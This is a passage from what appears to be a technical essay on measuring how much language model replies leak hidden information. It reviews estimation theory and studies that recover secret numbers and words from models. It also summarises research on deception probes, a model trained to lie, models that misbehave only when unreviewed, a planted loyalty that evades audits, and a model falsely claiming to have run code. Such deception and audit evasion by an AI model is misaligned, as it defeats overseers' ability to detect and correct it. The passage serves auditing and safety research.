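Leakage is easy to calculate from a channel table, but a language model's table is unknown and far too large to write out. An auditor instead estimates leakage from samples, each of which pairs a planted value of the property with the model's reply. Security researchers call this black-box estimation, while white-box methods work from a program's code. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, by Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, combines the two by analysing some parts of a program exactly and sampling the others. That suits programs that divide into small components, but a language model's reply depends on billions of weights at once, so auditors have to rely on samples alone.

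The simplest approach is to count how often each output occurs with each secret and use the frequencies as the channel's probabilities. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) reports that one well-known counting tool needs far more samples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs. If a system has a million equally likely outputs, 10,000 samples leave 99% of them unseen, and the counts can't improve on the prior guess for an unseen output.

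Counting overestimates leakage if the auditor tests the table on the same replies used to build it. Suppose 1,000 replies are all different. Each one occurs with exactly one value of the property, so according to the table every reply reveals the value with certainty, even if the replies are independent of it. The auditor therefore has to fit a guessing rule on some samples and score it on others, called held-out data.

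### Accuracy as a lower bound

Posterior vulnerability is the accuracy of the best possible rule for guessing X from a reply, so the true accuracy of any rule is a lower bound on it. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli et al., 2020) extends this to gain functions, where a rule's average gain is a lower bound on posterior g-vulnerability. The paper splits the estimate's error into the gap between the chosen rule and the best one, and the sampling error in scoring the chosen rule. The sampling error shrinks predictably as the held-out set grows.

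Suppose an auditor runs a test on 1,000 planted models, half of which have the behaviour, and guesses correctly for 675. The chance that this accuracy is off by more than five percentage points is below 2%, by Romanelli and Palamidessi's bound. The auditor can be confident that V(X|Y) is at least 62.5%, which means a min-entropy leakage of at least 0.32 bits. No similar calculation gives an upper limit, because an untried rule may do better.

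The share of planted models with the behaviour doesn't have to match the share among deployed models. If the auditor counts the guesses separately for each true value of the property, the counts give a small channel from property to guess, and the auditor can compute its leakage for any prior. The guess is computed from the reply, so this leakage is a lower bound on what the reply leaks.

### Calibration

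Mutual information has a similar lower bound, which uses a predictor that states probabilities. The predictor's cross-entropy is its average logarithmic loss. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show, it equals H(X|Y) plus a penalty, never negative, for the difference between the stated probabilities and the true posteriors. Therefore:

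- I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy

The auditor knows H(X) when the property is planted, and estimates the cross-entropy on held-out data.

This bound can be poor even when the guesses are excellent. Take a property with two equally likely values, and compare four predictors that always give the same probability to their preferred value:

| How often the preferred value is right | Probability stated | Cross-entropy | Lower bound on mutual information |
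|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1.33 bits | −0.33 bits |

The first predictor never guesses wrong, so the true mutual information is 1 bit, but its confidence is so low that the resulting lower bound is close to zero. The last two are as accurate as the second, but they are so confident that their mistakes greatly increase the log loss. A single mistake can distort the whole estimate. If a predictor gives the true answer a probability of one in a billion, that case alone adds 0.3 bits to the average log loss over 100 cases.

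A predictor is calibrated if the values it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a known decomposition of cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the cross-entropy that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and it equals the entropy of the property given the forecast. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the mutual information between the property and the forecast, which cannot exceed I(X;Y).

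A common correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The most probable value stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. An exponent of 0.32 turns the third predictor's 99.9% into 90%, and the lower bound rises from nothing to 0.53 bits. An exponent of 100 turns the first predictor's 51% into 98%, which gives a lower bound of 0.97 bits. The auditor has to choose the exponent using data that isn't used for the final score.

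Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimum at different points in training, so stopping when cross-entropy is lowest is a compromise that minimizes neither. They recommend training until refinement error is lowest and correcting the probabilities afterwards. A low or negative estimate of mutual information alongside high accuracy is a sign of poor calibration.

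### How much can samples certify?

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every method of estimation. Suppose that a method turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information, and that the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. Then, for N of at least 50, the method will almost always report at most:

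- 2 × ln N + 5 natural units, or about 2 × log₂ N + 7.2 bits

Such a method can certify at most 27 bits from a thousand samples and at most 47 from a million. It would need about 350 million samples to certify that replies reveal an entire 64-bit key.

The proof starts from the fact that mutual information never exceeds entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. It then compares two distributions, given N samples from either. The first has a vast number of values. The second keeps the most common of these, a few times N² of them, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of others. A rare value hardly ever appears twice in N samples, so the pattern of repeats looks the same for both distributions. The second has so few values that its entropy is at most about 2 × log₂ N plus a constant. A method that is reliable for the second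 distribution must therefore give a small lower bound for the first as well.

The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, and an auditor who planted the secrets knows their distribution. Suppose that a decoder, fixed in advance, recovers 100 random 64-bit keys out of 100. With 99% confidence, its accuracy is at least 95.5%. Fano's inequality then gives a mutual information of at least 60 bits, compared with the general limit of about 20 bits for 100 samples. So the theorem is a serious obstacle for estimates from naturally occurring data, but much less of one for planted secrets. It does not affect yes-or-no properties, because there is at most 1 bit to certify.

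The hard part of estimating the chance of a right guess is finding the best guessing rule. Cherubin and colleagues use rules that are universally consistent, meaning that their error approaches the Bayes error for every distribution as samples accumulate. One such rule for systems with finitely many outputs is the nearest-neighbour rule, which guesses the secret paired with the most similar output in the training data. On an artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, this rule needed 333 samples to converge and counting needed 35,016. On a system built so that neighbouring outputs always come from different secrets, the nearest-neighbour rule needed 29,863 samples and counting needed 22,908.

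Such reversals are unavoidable because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning rules, including random guessing, have the same expected error on outputs absent from the training data when averaged over every possible distribution. Learning works in practice because real systems are more regular than that average, but no estimator is guaranteed to come close to the Bayes error after a fixed number of samples. Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several estimators and using whichever converges fastest. *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) notes that underestimating leakage can mean missing a weakness in the system.

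Newer estimators of mutual information have not removed these difficulties. A popular kind trains a neural network to tell true pairs of X and Y from pairs shuffled at random. For one of these, InfoNCE, the estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared at a time, so with 1,024 examples the limit is 10 bits. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of estimator on data with known mutual information and found "no universal winner", as each kind was the best in some setting. Methods based on diffusion models avoid the ceiling on large values, but they need more computation.

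*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) observes that most fixes for neural estimators require more samples and computation, which makes them a poor fit when samples are scarce. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on many synthetic distributions to output the mutual information directly, along with an estimate of its uncertainty. That uncertainty estimate may be wrong for text unlike the synthetic data. For a planted property with a few values, an ordinary classifier and the bound H(X) − cross-entropy are simpler, and the auditor knows the direction of the error.

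### The best of many attempts

Auditors usually try many prompts and decoders and report the combination that worked best. If they choose it and score it on the same data, its score is too high. Suppose 20 useless decoders each guess a yes-or-no property with an even prior from the same 100 replies. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 59%, which looks like 0.24 bits of leakage where there is none. With 10,000 replies, the best would score about 51%.

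Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing among prompts is enough to cause it, even if no model is trained. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), private benchmarks have the bias too, because it comes from sampling noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly generate candidates and keep the ones that score well. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on fresh items by 10.8 percentage points with 16 selection items, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256.

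The solution is to choose the decoder on one set of replies and score it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to prompts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search for prompts ends, they freeze a shortlist and repeatedly split a separate pool of items, using one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to evaluate them. An auditor using such a procedure can try as many decoders as time allows, and a longer search can only make the lower bound more useful. Without fresh data, the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because a weak decoder makes it too low and selection makes it too high.

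### Information that a predictor can use

A decoder may fail even with unlimited samples because it belongs to too limited a class. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but nobody else can learn anything from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of predictors, F, which must include predictors that ignore the observation:

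- usable entropy: H_F(X|Y) = the lowest expected logarithmic loss of any predictor in F that sees Y
- usable information: I_F(Y→X) = H_F(X) − H_F(X|Y)

H_F(X) is the lowest loss a predictor in F can achieve without Y. If F contains every predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If F is smaller but still includes a predictor that outputs the prior, usable information is at most the mutual information. It is never negative on average, though *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single case, when the predictor would have done better without the input.

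Suppose an observer sees two random bits, and X is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information between X and the two bits is 1 bit. If the observer can only use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, the usable information is 0. Neither bit helps by itself, and no weighted sum can represent "exactly one of the bits is 1", so the best forecast is always 50%. If someone first compares the two bits and passes on the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase the information a limited observer can use, even though it can never increase mutual information.

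The same class can contain a good guesser even when usable information is zero. A weighted sum with a threshold can guess "differ" unless both bits are 0, which is right three times in four and gives 0.58 bits of min-entropy leakage. Logistic regression can make this guess, but the probabilities it assigns cannot achieve a lower expected logarithmic loss than ignoring the bits. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) generalises usable information by replacing the logarithmic loss with any utility function, such as accuracy.

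Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitably simple classes of predictors whose probabilities are never too extreme, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. If a search of such a class finds no predictor that works, that is evidence that none in the class does.

The hard part for a developer is choosing the class of predictors. A developer can test the claim that linear predictors cannot recover a secret, but an attacker doesn't have to use a linear predictor, and can also save today's replies and apply a better decoder in a few years.

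### Trained probes and control tasks

Researchers have long debated the same distinction for trained probes, which predict a property from a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations represent a property, or only that the probe has learned the task itself. They proposed control tasks to distinguish the two cases. In their main example, the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

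For the language model ELMo, the results were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so Hewitt and Liang advise caution in interpreting its accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

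Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can build, because it gives a tighter lower bound. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They also objected that a simple lookup table would solve the control task, and that the control task penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

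They also argued from the data-processing theorem. A model computes its activations from its input, so the activations cannot contain more information about a property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then measure only how much information sentences contain about the property, which is a fact about language and not about the model.

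For hidden properties, the strength of this argument depends on where the property is. If a secret number is in the prompt, finding it in the activations is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the replies leak the number, which may be lost when the model computes its replies from the activations. If the property is an objective trained into the weights, the prompt alone doesn't contain it, so the activations can reveal something that the prompt does not, though never more than the prompt and the weights together.

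Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how much information a good probe can miss. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and selected the best on validation data. In English, the word labels had 3.61 bits of entropy and the selected probe on activations from the model BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contained at least about 3.38 bits of information about the labels. They then compared BERT with fastText, which represents each word without its context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information as fastText's representations, because the word can in principle be recovered from them. In Turkish, however, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the probe on BERT had missed at least 0.13 bits.

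Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should find a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, and mentioned Xu and colleagues' work as a possibility. Under that definition, Hewitt and Liang were asking about the information that simple predictors can use, while Pimentel and colleagues were measuring the total. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned. A probe that has to memorise random labels therefore scores badly without any special tuning.

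One weakness of control tasks is the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a method in which the language model itself predicts the labels in response to a prompt. The method reached 74% accuracy on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

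Researchers still use both approaches. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reports selectivity, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to compare models' representations. In safety research, the more pressing concern is whether a probe works outside its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes, which researchers train on a model's activations under contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and probes matched to a type of deception had much more potential than a universal probe.

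Discarding information can even help a probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reduced activations to a few directions, found by having the model play different characters. Probes for deception and sycophancy worked better across datasets on these reduced activations than on the full ones. The reduction cannot add information, but it makes the remaining information easier to use on new data.

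### A probe that scores zero

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that if a probe for the truth stops working when a model lies, the fault may be in the probe. The failure does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time.

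He then fitted a linear probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. He scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case where the bit is 1 above a randomly chosen case where it is 0. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. At the model's final layer, the probe scored 0.006. A second linear probe, fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

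With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the first probe detects. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that detects the answer the model should give will rank the rival cases almost perfectly backwards. Reversing its score would give 0.994. Guesses about a yes-or-no property that are always wrong carry as much information as guesses that are always right.

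The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the bit. Since the bit was in the prompt, the probe may have read a retained copy of it, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that the model used this information when it lied.

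He describes a similar problem in comparisons between prompts. For one version of the instructions to the model Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe carried over from another version scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies, so the usual check on held-out data from the training conditions would not have revealed the new probe's failure.

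A failed probe shows that one predictor, fitted on particular data, did not recover the property under the conditions of the test. If the class of predictors is simple, the samples are plentiful and the training data resembles the test data, the failure is also good evidence that no predictor of the same kind would do well. Even then, it is not evidence that the mutual information is zero or that the outputs do not improve the observer's best guess.

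An auditor can make a failed probe more informative by planting a leak of known size and checking whether the same procedure finds it. If the procedure nearly always detects a planted leak of 0.1 bits but finds nothing in the real system, that result is evidence against a leak of similar size and form, but not against one in a different form, such as a code that only the intended reader can decrypt. To put an upper limit on what any observer could learn, a developer needs an argument about the channel itself, such as that a service with only eight fixed replies can leak at most 3 bits.

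## What have measurements on language models found?

When researchers plant a secret, they know its prior, so anyone can convert an observer's success rate into bits. If the observer guesses the secret correctly with probability s, the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂ (s / V(X)). Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on mutual information from the same success rate, and the cross-entropy of a decoder that outputs probabilities gives another. A better decoder could raise all three bounds.

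### Secret numbers in a prompt

Fairoze and colleagues put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the instructions of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it. They then sent 18 kinds of harmless request, including requests for lists or tables of random numbers, a recipe, a trivia quiz and a short paragraph. For each model and number length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each request. They trained decoders, most of them small language models, on 80% of the secrets and tested them on 10%.

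Six of the eight models gave away a single digit every time. The best results at other lengths, and the weakest at one digit, convert as follows:

| Secret | Model | Exact recovery | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information, by Fano | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | GPT-5.4 nano | 37% | 1.9 bits | 0.4 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 2 digits | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
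| 4 digits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 13.0 bits | 10.2 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 4 digits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 12.1 bits | 4.9 bits | 13.3 bits |

At four digits, Gemini's success rate is about half of Opus's. Its min-entropy leakage is lower by less than one bit, because both rates are thousands of times better than chance. Its guaranteed mutual information is lower by more than five bits, because Fano's inequality treats all the other numbers as equally likely after a wrong guess.

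The 82% came from an adaptive procedure with 50,000 training secrets. The observer first asks for random four-digit numbers and uses the reply to guess the secret's first digit. The next request asks for numbers that start with that digit, and so on through all four positions. With fixed requests, the best decoder recovered 44% of the secrets from Opus. On Gemini, the adaptive procedure lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. At list prices, collecting the training replies for the adaptive attack on Opus costs about $5,000, but the resulting decoder works against every user of the model.

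The best decoder for Gemini's eight-digit secrets got 41% of the digits right, against 10% by chance. If the gain is the fraction of digits guessed correctly, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the g-leakage is at least log₂ 4.1, or 2.0 bits. The leading digits leaked the most. A decoder recovered the first digit every time, which by itself makes a correct guess of the whole number ten times as likely, a min-entropy leakage of 3.3 bits.

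For two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, no decoder did better than chance at four digits or more, but this does not show that their replies are independent of the secret.

### Perfect guesses with poor probabilities

A decoder that always names a two-digit secret leaves no uncertainty, so both measures must equal 6.64 bits. Yet the lowest cross-entropy that Fairoze and colleagues report for Opus at two digits is 2.06 bits, which certifies only 6.64 − 2.06 = 4.58 bits of mutual information. The other models show the same gap:

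| Model | Digits right | Cross-entropy | Information certified by cross-entropy | Information implied by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits | 6.52 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits | 6.32 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits | 5.68 bits |

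The last column applies Fano's inequality to each digit. Both columns are lower bounds on the leakage, so the larger one is the better estimate. For Grok 4, the cross-entropy bound is a quarter of the Fano bound.

The gap comes from the decoders. A cross-entropy of 2.06 bits over two digits means the decoder typically gave each correct digit a probability of about 49%, which is enough to be right every time if no other digit gets a higher probability. This is the calibration problem described earlier, and rescaling the probabilities would probably close much of the gap. The team also chose the best accuracy and the best cross-entropy separately, so the two figures for a model may come from different decoders.

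### How representative are the best cases?

For each model and length, Fairoze and colleagues report the combination of request, decoder and number of replies that leaked most. Reporting only the highest result inflates the estimate, and the two-digit test set contained only 63 distinct numbers. But the effect in bits is small. If the team had tried a thousand combinations, and none could recover more than 83% of secrets, the chance that any would get all 63 right would be below 1%. A true rate of 83% would still mean 6.4 bits of min-entropy leakage.

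All 63 test numbers also occurred in the training data. This overlap fits the definition of vulnerability, which assumes an observer who knows the channel's row for every value of the secret, though it would be a serious flaw in most machine learning. Anyone can collect replies for all 100 two-digit numbers. In a separate test on ten numbers the decoder had not seen, it got 43% of the digits right for Opus and 70% for Gemini. Those figures measure how well the decoder generalises, so they understate what an observer who knew the rows for all 100 numbers could do.

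Other numbers in the context make recovery much harder. In one experiment, the team hid a four-digit secret in a memory file alongside a biography containing several other numbers. Decoders recovered the secret 0.3% of the time for Opus and about 1.2% for Gemini. These rates are 30 and 115 times chance, so the min-entropy leakage is still 4.9 and 6.8 bits, although nearly every guess is wrong.

Leakage also depended on the request. Requests for numbers of the same length as the secret revealed the most, while creative writing and two-turn chats leaked almost nothing about two-digit numbers. Ordinary requests did reveal one-digit secrets. The team sent 178 requests from real users and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, still recovered the digit in 61% of 80 test cases for Opus, a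 leakage of 2.6 bits out of a possible 3.3. For GPT-5.4, a decoder using only the length of the replies recovered it 41% of the time. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that most of this leakage comes from suppression, in which a model avoids mentioning the secret. For example, a model that must protect the number 47 leaves it out even from a list of random numbers.

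A model can reveal a secret number by leaving it out. Suppose a model with a two-digit secret lists 20 numbers, each drawn with equal probability from the other 99. After one list, about 82 candidates remain, for a min-entropy leakage of 0.3 bits. After ten lists, about 14 remain, and the leakage is about 2.9 bits. Decoders recovered far more than this from the leakiest models. One likely reason is that language models produce some numbers more often than others, and the absence of a common number reveals more than the absence of a rare one.

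The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from contexts with several numbers of the same length, only one of which was protected. For two-digit numbers, decoders recovered the protected number from Opus's outputs up to 38% of the time and the others about 1% of the time, which is chance level. Opus wrote the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini never wrote it.

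Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Avoidance doesn't fully explain how much a model leaks, since Opus avoids its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 does but leaks more.

Stronger wording also increased leakage. A decoder got 64% of the digits right when Opus had a long formal confidentiality policy, 43% with the standard instruction and 5% when Opus was simply told to keep the number private. The 5% is weak evidence that the short instruction is safe, because the team trained the decoder only on replies to the standard instruction, and one trained on replies to the short instruction might do better. Direct counts still support the team's reading, since casual wording produced almost no avoidance in Opus.

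### A user's memories

Many services store facts about their users and add them to the model's context. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 different selections of memories from one user's profile, asked it to do routine tasks, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 memories had been present. In one case, the context included a memory that the user had read two books on adoption. Opus did not mention the books when it wrote to a performance review committee, but the classifier could still detect that the memory was present.

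The classifier flagged 63.8% of memories that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent. For comparison, the team asked another language model to look for each memory in the text. It flagged 8.2% and 2.4%. The classifier can match that false-alarm rate by flagging only the clearest cases:

| Test | Present, flagged | Absent, flagged | Leakage at even odds | Leakage at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
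| Reading for the memory | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.40 bits | 0 bits |
| Classifier, clearest cases | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.16 bits | 0 bits |

A flag from the classifier at its usual setting doubles the odds that a memory is present. The flag changes the best guess only if the prior probability is above one third, so the min-entropy leakage is zero when the prior is lower, as with the auditor's test. The mutual information is about 0.075 bits at a 50% prior and 0.027 bits at a 10% prior.

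For an insurer deciding which customers to investigate, the clearest cases would be more useful than their leakage suggests. A flag at that setting raises the probability of a memory from a prior of 10% to 39%. These rates are averages over the 15 memories, so some memories may leak much more than others.

### Secret words in stories

A model can also reveal a word by trying to avoid it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story. They told the models not to mention the word or hint at it or, in a stronger version of the instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with it. No story contained the word. They then showed the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one matched a given word, so chance was 50%.

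| Model | Accuracy, "don't reveal" | Leakage | Accuracy, "actively hide" | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.67 bits | 26.7% | 0.55 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.64 bits | 25.0% | 0.58 bits |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.63 bits | 47.5% | 0.07 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.50 bits | 26.0% | 0.57 bits |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.35 bits | 30.3% | 0.48 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.15 bits | 21.0% | 0.66 bits |
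| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.22 bits | 8.8% | 0.87 bits |

Under the stronger instruction, six of the seven models scored well below chance. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast, and a guesser looking for patience picked the other story. Since vulnerability assumes the best guesser, the leakage figures for scores below 50% come from reversing the answers. (DeepSeek's 47.5% is within the range of chance.)

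GPT-5.4 has the largest leakage in the table, even though its accuracy of 8.8% would make it look like the best model at keeping secrets. The stronger instruction raised its min-entropy leakage from 0.22 to 0.87 bits, and the lower bound on mutual information from 0.02 to 0.57 bits.

To use the reversal, an observer has to know that the model received the stronger instruction. Holtzman and West also told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences. Opus then identified 59.5% of its own stories, less than the 75% it would get by reversing its original answers.

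A single guesser can score close to chance even when a model's outputs leak information. With the milder instruction, GPT-5.4 matched "entropy" to the right story every time and "justice" 86% of the time, but scored 0% for "bracket" and 4% for "copper". Its average over these four words was 47.5%. An observer who knew to reverse its answers for "bracket" and "copper" would score 95.5%.

Per-word results like these need caution because each model wrote only 15 stories per condition, one for each word. The 420 comparisons behind each percentage reuse those 15 stories, so they are far from independent, and the differences between models are less certain than they would be with 420 independent trials.

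The jokes in the same study illustrate the problem. When asked for a short joke, Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and one about a library for the other four. If each word always produced the same joke and all 15 words were equally likely, the jokes would leak 1 bit of min-entropy and 0.84 bits of mutual information. But Opus told only one joke per word, so the split could be chance, and Opus also told the library joke when it had no secret. Guessers could not match these jokes to words.

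A clearer pattern appeared when Sonnet had to hide its word. It wrote about a lighthouse in at least 10 of 15 stories, including those for "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room, so the absence of a lighthouse narrows down the secret, as the absence of a favourite number does.

The stronger instruction did protect the models against an observer who had to name the word outright. With up to 20 attempts, guessers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Min-entropy leakage cannot be calculated from these rates without a prior over possible words, which the guessers did not have. A developer who only cares whether someone can name the secret would favour the stronger instruction, but one who worries about an observer checking whether a suspected word is the secret would not.

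A better reader also recovers more information from the same text. DeepSeek matched 78% of its own stories to the right word, but Opus matched 87% of them, which raises the lower bound on leakage from 0.63 to 0.79 bits.

### Audits of planted properties

Most audits give the auditor no list of candidates. The gender model of Cywiński and colleagues is an exception: the auditor guesses once between two values, and the team averaged the results over a male and a female version. The auditor, a small language model, scored 50.5% when it saw only a refusal to state the user's gender, which is 0.01 bits of min-entropy leakage. It scored 97.7% when it could also have the model write the user's next message, which is 0.97 bits of min-entropy leakage and at least 0.84 bits of mutual information. With descriptions of features in the model's activations, it scored 87.0%, which is 0.80 bits of min-entropy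 leakage and at least 0.44 bits of mutual information.

In the secret-word task, the best method recovered the word 7.2% of the time after a direct question. The auditor knew only that there was a secret word. If the auditor had been choosing among 1,000 equally likely words, the leakage would be 6.2 bits, and with 10,000 words it would be 9.5 bits. We can't choose between these figures without a prior.

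The same difficulty affects *AuditBench*, where Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours and had ten guesses would succeed 71% of the time (10/14) by guessing at random, without asking the model anything. The 58% is therefore not evidence of leakage to an observer who has the list. It mainly measures how well the investigator finds the right hypothesis on its own.

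In these results, the better tool depends on the property. Ordinary questioning found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and adding summaries from an automated auditing program reduced this to 37. For a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, the summaries raised the count from 17 to 41.

Such success rates can rise with better tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave the investigator a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty. On the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, success rose from 42–44% to 83–91%. Doubling a success rate adds one bit of leakage, whatever the prior. Even against the 71% success rate from random picks, the new rates imply 0.2 to 0.35 bits of leakage. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached similar rates on these models with their best text-based tool,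 so the improvement doesn't show that access to activations is necessary.

Auditors can also use fine-tuning to detect hidden behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave in one of five ways, but only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies each, failed to distinguish these models from controls. The team then trained each model on examples that openly showed each behaviour, changing only 5% of its parameters. Four of the five models readily learned the behaviour they already had but not the others.

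If an auditor named each model's quickest-learned behaviour and was right for four models out of five, the min-entropy leakage would be 2 bits out of a possible 2.3. The fifth model, trained to leave tasks unfinished, didn't learn any behaviour readily, and an auditor who knew this could identify its behaviour by elimination. But five models are too few for a reliable rate, and the paper reports how fast each model learned, not how often an auditor would name the right behaviour. The method also found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tended to claim it had run code when it had not, a behaviour nobody had planted.

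What an auditor knows in advance can affect detection more than the technique they use. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a planted loyalty, using 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that there was a hidden objective, that it was a loyalty, or what activated it. Detection rose modestly once they knew who the loyalty was to. A true detection rate of almost 10% could still produce no detections in 30 replies, so these results do not show that the replies leak nothing.

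The following table compares the audits. "Open" means that the auditor had no list of candidates, which leaves the prior undefined:

| Audit | Candidates and prior | Access | Evidence per verdict | Success | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues, gender | 2, even | Text | One refusal and one added sample | 97.7% | 0.97 bits |
| Cywiński and colleagues, gender | 2, even | Activations | One refusal | 87.0% | 0.80 bits |
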